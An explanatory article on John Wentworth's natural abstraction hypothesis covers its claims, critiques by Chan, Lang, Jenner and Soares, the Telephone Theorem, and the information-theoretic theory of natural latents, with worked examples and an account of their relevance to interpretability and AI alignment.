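# The natural abstraction hypothesis, and what it means for interpretability and for retargeting a network's search

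## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis say?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the physical world has a limited set of good high-level summaries, that most human concepts (such as "tree", "temperature" and "water bottle") are among them, and that many other minds, including artificial neural networks, will learn roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2020. A natural abstraction is a summary that many different learning systems would come to use. People have a reasonable chance of recognising their own concepts inside an AI system if most of those concepts are natural abstractions, but may find the inside of the system foreign if few are.

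A gear illustrates this kind of summary. A sixty-gram steel gear contains more than 6 × 10²³ atoms, and a complete description would give the position and velocity of every one. A person standing a metre away needs almost none of this to predict the gear's effects. The speed of rotation determines how fast the next shaft turns, and the temperature determines how much the gear warms the air around it. With the mass and one or two other quantities, the person can predict nearly everything else. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022), an interview for the podcast AXRP, Wentworth gives the similar example of a water bottle, whose position is fixed by about six numbers, with a few more for the lid, although it consists of roughly a mole of particles.

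### Wentworth's three claims

The standard statement of the hypothesis, from Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), has three parts. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information about the system that matters far away from it fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. "Far away" is meant broadly and can refer to distance in space or time, or more generally to a long chain of causes between the system and the thing to be predicted.

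Abstractability is the least controversial part, since science could hardly work without it. An engineer can model a resistor with one equation, V = IR, without tracking its molecules. Wentworth also gives the example of a sled on a slope. Billions of things could conceivably affect its speed, from its material to the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent result.

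Human-compatibility is a further claim that physics does not settle. A world could have excellent short summaries while its inhabitants used quite different concepts, kept for reasons of history or custom. In a plain-language summary on the website of the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, Wentworth makes the claim only for "most human concepts". In the interview with Filan, Wentworth said that social pressure turns some words, especially political ones, into bad abstractions.

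Convergence, the boldest of the three, concerns what goes on inside a mind. Good predictions are not enough to establish it. A program that simulated the gear atom by atom would predict its motion very well without having any variable for speed. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) makes the same point about a simulated forest, which contains all the information about trees but nothing that identifies a tree. A system could also encrypt all its inputs, decrypt its outputs and behave optimally while its internal activity looked like noise. Convergence therefore depends on real minds having limits, or a history, that favour compact internal summaries.

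Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as ultimately an empirical matter and proposed an experiment for each part. To test abstractability, he proposed simulating something realistic in detail and calculating whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional. To test human-compatibility, he would check whether that information corresponds to concepts that people recognise. To test convergence, he would train various systems in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then look for those abstractions inside the trained systems. He eventually wanted an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that could identify the abstractions of any environment. The project began with theory because brute-force calculation would have required infeasible integrals over an enormous number of noise variables.

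### A finer breakdown

Two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed the programme in *Natural Abstractions* and found no major experiments yet. They replaced the three-part statement with a longer list, which keeps abstractability as a background assumption. (Abstractability would be false of the gear if nobody could predict the next shaft's motion without following individual atoms.) They call the rest the universality hypothesis and divide it into four claims.

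The first claim is that minds learn subsets of one common pool of abstractions. One mind may track the gear's angle and speed, and another its mass or temperature, but nearly all minds ignore the same vast set of other details, such as the thermal motion of a particular atom. The claim would be false if other minds predicted the gearbox equally well, each from its own set of quantities that had nothing to do with speed, mass or temperature.

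The claim about "nearly all minds" must specify which minds it covers, or a defender could dismiss any counterexample as an exception. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Wentworth's working answer is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". These are systems of many parts that some process has adjusted in small steps, as evolution did with brains and training does with neural networks. The atom-by-atom simulator is excluded because a programmer wrote it directly.

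The next claim is that the common pool of concepts is roughly discrete. Let ω be the gear's speed of rotation and T its temperature. A mind could track ω and T separately, or it could track only the combined quantity ω^α · T^β for some pair of numbers α and β. This quantity is the speed when α = 1 and β = 0, and the temperature when α = 0 and β = 1. Between them lies a continuous range of hybrids, each of which keeps slightly different information about the gear. Discreteness means that minds use speed and temperature but not the hybrids. If researchers examined a hundred trained networks and found values of α and β scattered over the whole range, the claim would be false, and someone who had found something close to "speed" in a network could never be sure that it was speed. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow some ambiguity, because minds with different needs may do best with slightly different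 versions of a concept, but they require it to be too small for neighbouring concepts to overlap.

Even if the pool is discrete, two minds might draw on parts of it that hardly overlap, so the hypothesis also includes the claim that general-purpose minds can learn all of it. Somebody who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will acquire one from very few examples. An engineer who has never thought about the temperature of gears can start as soon as a hot one causes trouble. The claim would be false if an AI system predicted the behavior of gearboxes using a quantity that no human could grasp, however well taught. Chan, Lang and Jenner add the caveat that a much larger system may keep track of more detail than a human can hold in mind. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because it may be hard to tell from outside whether a concept is alien to people or merely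 too big for them.

The fourth claim is that humans and machine-learning models both use abstractions from the pool. This would be false if networks learned to predict gearboxes without containing anything that corresponded to speed, or if speed were a human convention that other minds do without. The claim doesn't require humans or models to use the whole pool, which may contain many abstractions that no human has yet had a use for. The possible applications to AI depend heavily on this claim, because the other three could hold for some large class of minds that excluded either people or the networks they build.

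*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) separates the idea that the world supplies compact summaries from the idea that similar learners end up alike. It uses an analogy from biology. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to move fast through water, but the resemblance also depends on both having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same sea and have an entirely different shape. Similarly, two networks might both represent the gear's speed because they had similar data and designs, while a different kind of learner formed different concepts. This hypothesis is weaker than Wentworth's but accounts for most of the same observations, so agreement between two similar networks is only modest evidence that any mind would arrive at the same concept.

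### The narrower proposal about redundancy

Wentworth has also proposed a mathematical account of natural abstractions as functions of information that a system encodes many times over. Chan, Lang and Jenner call this the redundant information hypothesis and warn that people often conflate it with universality. The gear's speed of rotation is redundant in this sense because we can work it out from any small patch of the gear, by averaging the velocities of the patch's atoms and allowing for its distance from the axis. A single atom's velocity isn't redundant, since a patch on the far side of the gear doesn't contain enough information to recover it.

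Some basic notions from probability and information theory make this exact. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If a gear has eight possible speeds, all equally likely, the entropy of its speed is 3 bits, or three well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

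I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after learning Y. Suppose that each patch of the gear is large enough to reveal the speed exactly, that the temperature is fixed, and that the jitter of the atoms in one patch has nothing to do with the jitter in another. Two distant patches then have 3 bits of mutual information.

Conditional independence describes what happens to those bits once an observer knows the speed. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if

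P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) · P(Y | Z),

which means that somebody who already knows Z learns nothing more about X from Y. The two patches meet this condition when Z is the speed, because the speed was all they had in common. The speed is also an example of a latent, a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes but does not observe directly: an observer sees patches of moving metal and infers the one rotation that accounts for them all. Wentworth's later theory of "natural latents" builds on variables of this sort.

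Redundancy does not by itself guarantee universality, because the gear's speed would be present in every patch even if no mind ever took an interest in it. Minds may also converge on concepts that the redundancy account does not cover. In the interview with Filan, Wentworth distinguished physical abstractions such as "water bottle" from mathematical ones such as "information" or "agency", and Chan, Lang and Jenner observe that the theory does not directly cover the mathematical kind.

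Redundancy is also too weak a test. Anyone can read the hybrid ω^α · T^β off a patch of the gear as easily as the speed, so all the hybrids that discreteness rules out pass. The proposal is only that every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information, not the reverse. It still has content because most information about the gear is not redundant. The physical argument for the hypothesis is about why noise and distance should wipe out nearly everything else. As of March 2023, according to Chan, Lang and Jenner, no theorem implied any form of universality, and Wentworth was less confident of the particular formal definitions of redundancy than of most of the other claims. People and networks might still share their concepts even if those definitions failed.

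### Where the idea came from

Wentworth developed the idea in public on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety discussion takes place. The posts include a toy model of causal abstraction from December 2019 and "Public Static: What is Abstraction?" from June 2020, which introduced the mathematical core, that the internal details of far-apart systems are independent given their summaries. *Alignment By Default*, from August 2020, started from the observation that some neural networks trained only to predict their data had a simple internal marker for "tree", which could be one neuron, one channel, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons. This was true across a fair range of designs and datasets. Wentworth's explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction, which a system with limited capacity will find useful whatever its design.

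Philosophers have an older notion of natural kinds, categories that reflect real structure in the world rather than human convention. They disagree about whether any exist and, if so, which ones. Wentworth's hypothesis is broadly in line with the view that natural kinds exist, but it includes artefacts more readily. Philosophers dispute whether a car could be a natural kind, while Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest that cars are probably a natural abstraction in the same way as trees.

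Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use "universality" for the closely related claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together compute something. Universality is narrower than Wentworth's hypothesis because it concerns only networks, but it is also more demanding because it covers how a network calculates as well as what information it keeps. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner judged the evidence for universality to be mixed.

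### Why it matters for AI safety, and how researchers look inside a network

People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum states that make them up. Anyone who wants an AI system to look after such things has to specify them in terms that the system uses. If the hypothesis is true, a capable system probably has the relevant concepts already. Researchers could then look for them, and perhaps set the system's own planning to aim at one of them, a proposal that Wentworth calls retargeting the search. If it is false, they may first have to find ways of making AI systems use human concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner, who are sceptical of much else in the programme, agree that the answer is crucial to how difficult alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) will be. Shared concepts would not make a system safe, because it could use the same concepts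 as people and still pursue different goals.

Researchers study a network's activity to find out whether it has a given concept. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called the network's activity at that layer. The pattern of numbers that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space. This is useful because a feature, a single property of the input that the network encodes, often corresponds to a direction in that space. For example, in a network that processes videos of gears, the activity might lie further along a certain direction when a gear turns faster.

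A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property from a network's activity. They might show the network ten thousand videos of gears, record its activity, and fit a probe that predicts the gears' speed. If the probe also works on new videos, the activity contains information about speed in an accessible form, although the network may not use it. Researchers must think of speed before they can probe for it, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't require them to choose a property in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a large stock of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers must then work out what each feature represents. Steering tests whether a feature has any effect. Researchers edit the activity while the network is running, for instance by adding some of the "speed" direction, and check whether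 the network's predictions change as they would for a faster gear.

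## Why would different minds settle on the same summaries of the world?

The case for convergence starts with physics. Noise destroys most details of a physical system before they can affect anything far away, so a mind that needs to predict distant or later events has little choice about what to track. Supporters also argue from how evolution and training shape minds with limited memory.

### A gas in a box

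Wentworth's main example is a gas in a sealed, insulated box. Suppose an observer has measured the position and velocity of every molecule almost perfectly. When two molecules collide, a tiny error in where they touch becomes a larger error in the directions they fly off, so each collision multiplies the observer's uncertainty. If the factor were ten, an error of one part in 10²⁰ would grow as large as the velocity itself after twenty collisions. A molecule of ordinary air has that many collisions in a few billionths of a second. Better instruments hardly help, because a tenfold gain in precision would delay this by only one collision.

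Collisions leave a few quantities unchanged. Energy passes from molecule to molecule, but the total stays the same, as do the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Once the rest of the observer's information has gone, the best available prediction is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for molecular velocities in a gas that has settled down. It gives a molecule of mass m the velocity v with a probability proportional to

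exp(−m|v|² / 2kT),

where k is a constant of nature and T is the temperature. In a simple gas of N single atoms, the total energy E fixes the temperature through E = (3/2)NkT. Wentworth, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), concludes that energy, particle count and volume sum up everything of use for predicting the gas after a short time, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence with a radically different kind of mind.

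Nate Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, makes the same argument about a single molecule. He imagines trying to predict the velocity of particle number 57 after a long time. In a purely classical world, a being with precise enough knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power could calculate it. Everyone else has to use the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. A somewhat smarter observer will not discover some further quantity, a "double-energy", that slightly improves the prediction. In this example, greater intelligence brings no new concepts until it amounts to near-omniscience, which is reassuring for anyone worried about alien concepts.

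### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth generalised the gas example in a result from 2021, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. It concerns a chain of variables

M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …

in which each one depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. M₀ could be the state of a hot toaster, with the later variables as the states of successive layers of air between the toaster and a thermometer. For the gas, Mₙ is the complete state of the molecules at the nth moment. Each stage has to include every route by which information could get through. If all the players forget a message and one of them later finds it in a notebook, the notebook was part of the stages in between.

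The proof begins with the fact that a later stage can't contain more information about the start than the stage before it, since everything it has came through that stage:

I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ).

Mutual information is never negative. A sequence that can only fall, and can't fall below zero, must converge, so the loss from one stage to the next eventually becomes as small as we like. That loss equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), the amount that somebody who already knows the later stage could still learn about the start by looking back at the earlier one. Now let

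fₙ(Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ),

the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the possible starting states after seeing stage n. This function keeps everything that the stage reveals about the start. When looking back teaches the observer almost nothing, the probabilities hardly change between neighbouring stages, so fₙ(Mₙ) ≈ fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁). Whatever information persists is therefore in a quantity that the observer could calculate from any late stage, with nearly the same result each time.

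Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives an exact version of the theorem for variables with finitely many values. Two neighbouring stages contain equal information about the start if and only if, for every pair of their values that can occur together, both values give the same probabilities for the start. Chan, Lang and Jenner later published a full proof of the limiting version.

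Suppose the first message in the game is either "red" or "blue" and either loud or quiet, with all four combinations equally likely, which makes 2 bits. Every player passes on the loudness correctly but mishears the colour one time in ten. The information about the colour falls to 0.53 bits after one whisper, 0.32 after two, 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten. The information about the loudness stays at 1 bit, so the total falls from 2 bits towards 1. A player far down the line knows the original loudness but has to guess the colour. In the long run, any information that players don't pass on almost perfectly disappears.

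However, no single copy has to be accurate, because the average of many copies can carry the information. Wentworth gives the example of someone who cuts two pieces of string to match a third, each with a random error of typical size σ, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. After twenty rounds they have about a million pieces. Each piece typically differs from the original length by about 4.5σ, but their average is typically off by only σ, because each round spreads its new errors over twice as many pieces.

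### Redundancy by resampling

The summary in the Telephone Theorem depends on the choice of chain. Layers of air leading from the toaster to the thermometer might preserve different information from layers leading to the window. Wentworth therefore looked for a definition that needs only a list of variables X₁, …, X_N and their joint probabilities, and arrived at redundant information, which Chan, Lang and Jenner distinguish from universality.

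The definition uses a procedure called resampling. Start with actual values for all the variables. Pick one variable at random, throw its value away, and draw a new value from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others. Then pick another and do the same, many times over. The redundant information is whatever the final values X^∞ still reveal about the original ones X⁰:

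RedInfo = I(X⁰; X^∞).

The smallest useful example has two variables, a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, someone who discards either value can recover it from the other, so the bit survives any number of these redraws. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redraw has a one-in-ten chance of introducing a mistake. After ten redraws, alternating between coin and paper, the newest value carries less than 0.01 bits of information about what the paper originally said.

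A gear has many patches, and each one reveals how fast the gear is turning. If we discard the state of one patch and sample a new one based on the rest, the patch will turn at the same speed, but its atoms will jitter differently. Repeating this all over the gear erases the original jitter and keeps the rotation.

Imperfect copies can preserve information indefinitely only if there are infinitely many of them. Suppose n people measure a stick, each with a typical error of σ, and we alternately redraw the stick's length from the measurements and the measurements from the length. Each round shifts the length by roughly σ/√n, so after t rounds it has drifted by about σ√(t/n). A million measurements therefore preserve the length to within about σ for roughly a million rounds.

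Wentworth argued that anything that persists along an endless chain must also survive resampling. If an observer can calculate a quantity from every late stage, they can still recover it from the other stages after a variable in one stage is redrawn. Chan, Lang and Jenner found this argument plausible but regarded it as a sketch, and the final state X^∞ still lacked a precise definition. They also noticed that the procedure counts too much information as redundant. If every variable has exactly one perfect duplicate, all the information qualifies, although most of it appears in only two places. Requiring information to appear in many places would mean redrawing several variables at a time, and nobody had a principled way to choose how many. Wentworth's later work on natural latents keeps the idea of redundancy but drops the resampling.

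### Limited memory and varied tasks

Physics limits what an observer can predict, but that alone doesn't explain why a mind would represent energy. For this, the hypothesis relies on an argument about selection. Any mind is far smaller than the world and has to discard nearly all the information about it. Evolution and training favour minds that use their limited memory for information that improves their predictions. Suppose a mind can store only three numbers about the gas. The position of particle 57 would improve a few predictions for a few billionths of a second. Energy, particle count and volume help to predict how hard the gas will push on the lid at any later time, and whether the box will burn a hand.

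Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, because noise drowns out the effects of single hairs before they reach the mouse. A dog chasing the cat would need the same information, although it has a different brain and the opposite aim. Redundant information is also easy to acquire. A child who breaks one pencil and finds graphite inside has learned what is inside nearly all pencils, and could have learned it from any of them.

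The variety of tasks matters as much as the shortage of memory. A device that only sounds an alarm when the product of a gear's speed ω and temperature T gets too high can store ωT and forget both factors. A device that must also predict the next shaft's motion and the warmth of the surrounding air needs to store enough to recover each factor separately. This partly explains why minds with many uses for a gear would avoid the hybrid quantities that the discreteness claim rules out. The explanation is incomplete because a device could store ωT and ω/T, which together fix both speed and temperature. To explain why minds would represent speed and temperature as separate concepts, we need a further reason why that form is easier to learn or use.

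This argument has not been proved. Wentworth has a separate programme of "selection theorems", which would show that any system under a certain selection pressure develops a certain property. One hoped-for theorem would show that selected minds use natural abstractions. In 2025 Wentworth described the study of how minds represent the world's structure as "much more wide open" than the study of the physical systems themselves.

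Even a compact summary may be very hard to learn. A reader who commented on Wentworth's 2025 update pointed out that training improves a network in small steps, each of which has to help a little. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, the number of steps needed is exponential in 1,000. If the network can build the solution from useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the number is exponential in 50 instead. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously, but a known example supports it. The rule for checking whether a fixed subset of a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s is very short, yet ordinary training takes so many steps to find it that for large subsets it practically never does. Two minds with the same environment and the same need for economy might therefore end up with different concepts because they learned things in a different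 order.

### How far the theorems reach

The Telephone Theorem describes the limit of an endless chain, and the information behind most useful concepts is lost long before that. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but, as Chan, Lang and Jenner observe, it makes no predictable difference in another galaxy, and none at all by the heat death of the universe. Taken literally, the theorem would put the gear's speed in the same class as the jitter of its atoms.

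If the first stage of a finite chain contains 3 bits about the start and 1,000 steps follow, the losses can't add up to more than 3 bits, so at least one step must lose 0.003 bits or less. Chan, Lang and Jenner sketch a related result about removing variables one at a time, which Wentworth had described to them. The hope is that recognisable concepts sit on plateaus, where information holds steady for a while before falling again. But this counting argument doesn't determine where a plateau will be, how long it will last or whether a mind would want the information on it.

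Soares raised the same objection to the resampling version after long conversations with Wentworth and an attempt to construct small examples. The theorem turned out to need a literally infinite set of variables. In one of Soares's examples, the mutual information in the infinite system was not even the limit of its values in larger and larger finite ones. The stick shows how this can happen, since any finite number of measurements eventually loses the length while an infinite number keeps it. Soares wrote that the theorem did not apply to windows, because the world has only finitely many of them. He considered this fatal to the theorem as it stood, but thought somebody could plausibly repair it.

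The Telephone Theorem also does not show that the surviving summary is small. If every player in the game could pass on an encyclopaedia without error, the summary would be the whole encyclopaedia. Something similar happens when starlight crosses light-years of almost empty space and arrives with much of its detail intact. The list for the gas is short because the laws of mechanics conserve very little when molecules collide in a box. Wentworth had written that the claim about low-dimensional summaries was basically proven, but he conceded in reply to Chan, Lang and Jenner that this was too strong. He had assumed, from experience with physics, that whatever a system conserves will be low-dimensional, and he now thought this was arguably false in general.

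A further line of work might have filled part of the gap. Statisticians call a summary of some data "sufficient" if it keeps everything that the data reveal about an unknown quantity θ. For measurements that follow a bell curve, the sample mean and variance are sufficient for the curve's centre and width, however many measurements there are. The classical Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem concerns independent samples from one distribution. Under certain regularity conditions, a sufficient summary can stay the same size as the data grow only if the distribution belongs to the exponential family, meaning that it has the form

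P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here g(x) is the short list of quantities to add up over the data, f(θ) holds their weights, h(x) is a factor that doesn't depend on θ, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution has this form, with g(v) = |v|² and f = −m/2kT. The exponential form depends on the ordinary definition of sufficiency. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem* (2022) replaces the usual likelihood with versions that statisticians use for robust estimation, and the distributions with fixed-size summaries are then power laws instead.

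Wentworth extended the classical theorem from independent samples to networks in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If the summary consists of D numbers and each variable has at most k neighbours, fewer than k²D variables can break the exponential form. With three numbers and six neighbours, that is fewer than 108, even in a system of a million variables. Wentworth hoped to combine this result with resampling to prove that natural abstractions always leave the details of a system in exponential form. A program could then have stored an abstraction as a few functions and weights instead of an enormous table of probabilities, which would have made the planned experiments much easier to run. But Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof contained an error and that he thought the claim itself was 80% likely to be false.

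Soares raised a different objection, which applies even to the part that Wentworth did prove. The generalised theorem assumes that a small sufficient summary exists, but the existence of such summaries was what needed explaining. An unknown quantity can be small without having a small sufficient summary. For example, the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, but no summary much shorter than the full list of measurements keeps everything they reveal about it. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and said that he had kept confusing the size of the quantity with the size of the summary.

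Wentworth also conceded, in a comment on Soares's review, that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty" of extending the results to finite approximations. But he doubted that this mistake fully explained why he and Soares saw the work so differently. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that rough proofs were appropriate while the right definitions were still unknown, since there was little point in polishing a theorem about the wrong object. Soares thought Wentworth had good intuitions and a research direction worth pursuing, but had oversold his technical results. Another commenter, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, had always understood the mathematics to be tentative and did not feel misled.

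They still disagree about how much the world resembles the gas. We infer the energy of a gas from the few molecules that strike a thermometer, without adding up the energy of every molecule. As Soares retells it, Wentworth's idea is that a person who forgot everything about one window could likewise guess its width, height and tint fairly well from other windows, and that perhaps these inferable properties are what make up the concept. Soares found this interesting but was unsure whether it was circular, because one must already know which objects are windows. He also guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would include a great many other abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives would determine which of them it used. The gas argument can't rule this out, because a box of gas conserves three quantities and scrambles everything else within moments,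 while a street has far more regularities lasting hours or decades than any one mind could track.

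## When is one mind's concept guaranteed to exist in another's?

The Telephone Theorem needs an infinite chain of variables, which doesn't exist in the real world. Wentworth and David Lorell have since developed a theory that needs only two variables and accounts for errors of any size. It concerns two minds that make the same predictions about something but may explain them differently. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when the first mind can be certain that the information in one of its concepts is also present in the second mind's concepts.

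The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions while having entirely different internal structures. Shared predictions therefore cannot guarantee shared concepts without some further condition.

### Mediation and redundancy

Call the two minds Alice and Bob, as the paper does. Both are interested in two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas. Each has a probabilistic model, M^A or M^B, and the two models agree about the observables:

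P(X₁, X₂ | M^A) = P(X₁, X₂ | M^B).

Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else. Alice's model uses a latent variable Λ^A to explain how the observables are connected, and Bob's uses Λ^B, which may be a completely different variable.

A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent for anyone who knows it:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

For a gas that has settled in a fixed container, the temperature is a mediator. Once Alice knows it, she can learn practically nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by looking at those in the other. The theory assumes both agents' latents mediate, because a model that left some of the connection between chunks unexplained would be incomplete.

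A latent is redundant if each observable is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature passes this test too, since Alice can measure it very precisely from either chunk.

Many variables meet only one of the conditions. The complete state of the first chunk mediates, but nobody could work it out from the second chunk. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the two chunks share a more exact temperature. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

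### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ′. If Λ′ has the value v with probability p given Λ, then the probability that both equal v is p × p, because they are independent, and also p, because they always match. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1, and Λ′ has only one possible value once Λ is known.

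Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately. Let ε_med = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) be the information that the observables still give about each other after Λ, and let ε₁ = H(Λ′ | X₁) and ε₂ = H(Λ′ | X₂) be the uncertainty about Λ′ that each observable leaves. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁, Λ)
≤ I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ) + ε₁
= I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂, Λ) + ε₁
≤ ε_med + ε₂ + ε₁.

The first line splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that knowing X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The second line brings X₂ into the first term, which can't make it smaller. The third splits that term in two. The last step holds because X₁ can't provide more information about Λ′ than remains unknown once X₂ is known. Small errors in the conditions therefore produce only a small error in the conclusion, a guarantee that the theorems about infinite systems lacked.

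### Both halves of the guarantee

Suppose Alice's latent is natural, and therefore redundant. Bob's latent mediates, so Alice's is a function of Bob's. She doesn't need to know anything else about Bob's model. If Bob's latent is also natural, the same argument works in reverse, and the two latents contain the same information.

The other half of the theorem is that Alice gets this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Suppose that her latent mediates and is a function of any latent that Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which mediates trivially because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. That is the redundancy condition, so her latent is natural.

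A model that predicts the second half of a document directly from the first, without positing any hidden cause, in effect makes Bob's choice and uses X₁ as its latent. The theorem covers such a model, but guarantees only that the concept can be calculated from the latent, not that the model has a separate variable for it. If Bob's latent is the state of every molecule in the first chunk, for example, it determines the temperature, but Bob need not represent temperature separately.

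The theorem also determines a latent only up to a change of variables. Under it, describing a gear by its speed ω and temperature T is equivalent to describing it by ωT and ω/T, so the claim that minds share a discrete set of concepts needs other support.

Wentworth and Lorell give an informal argument for expecting natural latents in real minds. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system with limited memory will tend to use it. It is also the largest possible redundant variable, so a system that has to cope with the failure of individual inputs will tend to track it.

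### A worked example with coins

A coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches of flips. The bias mediates between them exactly, so ε_med = 0.

Let Λ′ be the majority side in the first batch (the paper uses the median flip, which is equivalent). The first batch determines Λ′ exactly, so ε₁ = 0. The second batch also nearly always reveals it, unless the coin is close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within roughly 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the majority side is in doubt when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. This range has a prior probability of 0.06, and within it the uncertainty is about one bit, which suggests an average error of around 0.06 bits. The full calculation gives ε₂ = 0.058.

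The paper's general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, so it allows someone who knows the bias at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority side. Tracking the two errors separately, as in the derivation above, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Both bounds are fairly close to the true figure of about 0.04 bits.

Unlike the bias, the majority side is a poor mediator, although it is nearly redundant. It contains at most one bit, while the two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, because a coin that lands heads 700 times in one batch will land heads roughly 700 times in the next.

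### Why noise rules out exact natural latents

Now take two fair bits, X₁ and X₂, that agree 90% of the time. Their mutual information is 0.53 bits. If Alice uses X₁ as her latent, it mediates perfectly, but somebody who sees only X₂ is left with

H(X₁ | X₂) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty about it. If she uses a constant, redundancy holds perfectly, but she has explained none of the 0.53 bits. Either way the error is about as large as the connection that she wanted to explain.

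No other choice of latent would be exact. A redundant latent must satisfy f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) in every case that can occur. All four combinations of the two bits can occur, so f₁(0), f₁(1), f₂(0) and f₂(1) must all be equal, and the latent is a constant. An exact natural latent exists only when the table of joint probabilities splits into separate blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent inside each block, and the latent is then the block's label. A coin toss and a perfect record of it have two such blocks, heads and tails, but if the record is ever wrong, the blocks merge.

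Information theorists had studied both conditions long before. As *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains, Wyner's common information is the least information that any exact mediator can contain, and Gács and Körner's is the most that each observable can determine on its own. An exact natural latent can exist only if the two quantities are equal. For the two bits, Wyner's is 0.87 and Gács and Körner's is 0, while the mutual information is 0.53.

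Observations are nearly always noisy, so the theory has to use approximations. A weaker form of redundancy also helps. No number of flips determines a coin's bias exactly, so the bias is never a function of either batch. But we can measure how much the second batch adds to what the first reveals about the bias, which is I(Λ; X₂ | X₁). Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "stochastic" if it mediates and such additions are close to zero, and "deterministic" if each observable nearly fixes its value.

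*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives a rule for the weaker errors that holds for any two observables and any latent:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The left side measures the information about the latent that each observable lacks and the other could supply. It equals the latent's information about the observables minus the information they share, plus any dependence between them that the latent doesn't explain. Making a latent simpler reduces its information about the observables but may increase the unexplained dependence.

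For pairs of normally distributed measurements, the post works out the best possible trade-off between how much of their mutual information a latent leaves unexplained and how much information about the latent each measurement lacks. Measurements with a correlation of 0.8 have 0.74 bits of mutual information. If a latent explains all of it, each measurement lacks at least 0.42 bits of information about the latent. Leaving 0.05 bits of the mutual information unexplained reduces that minimum shortfall to 0.26 bits. If the unexplained information and the shortfall must be equal, neither can be less than 0.16 bits. For a latent that explains everything, the minimum shortfall grows toward half a bit as the measurements become more alike, but it is zero when they are identical.

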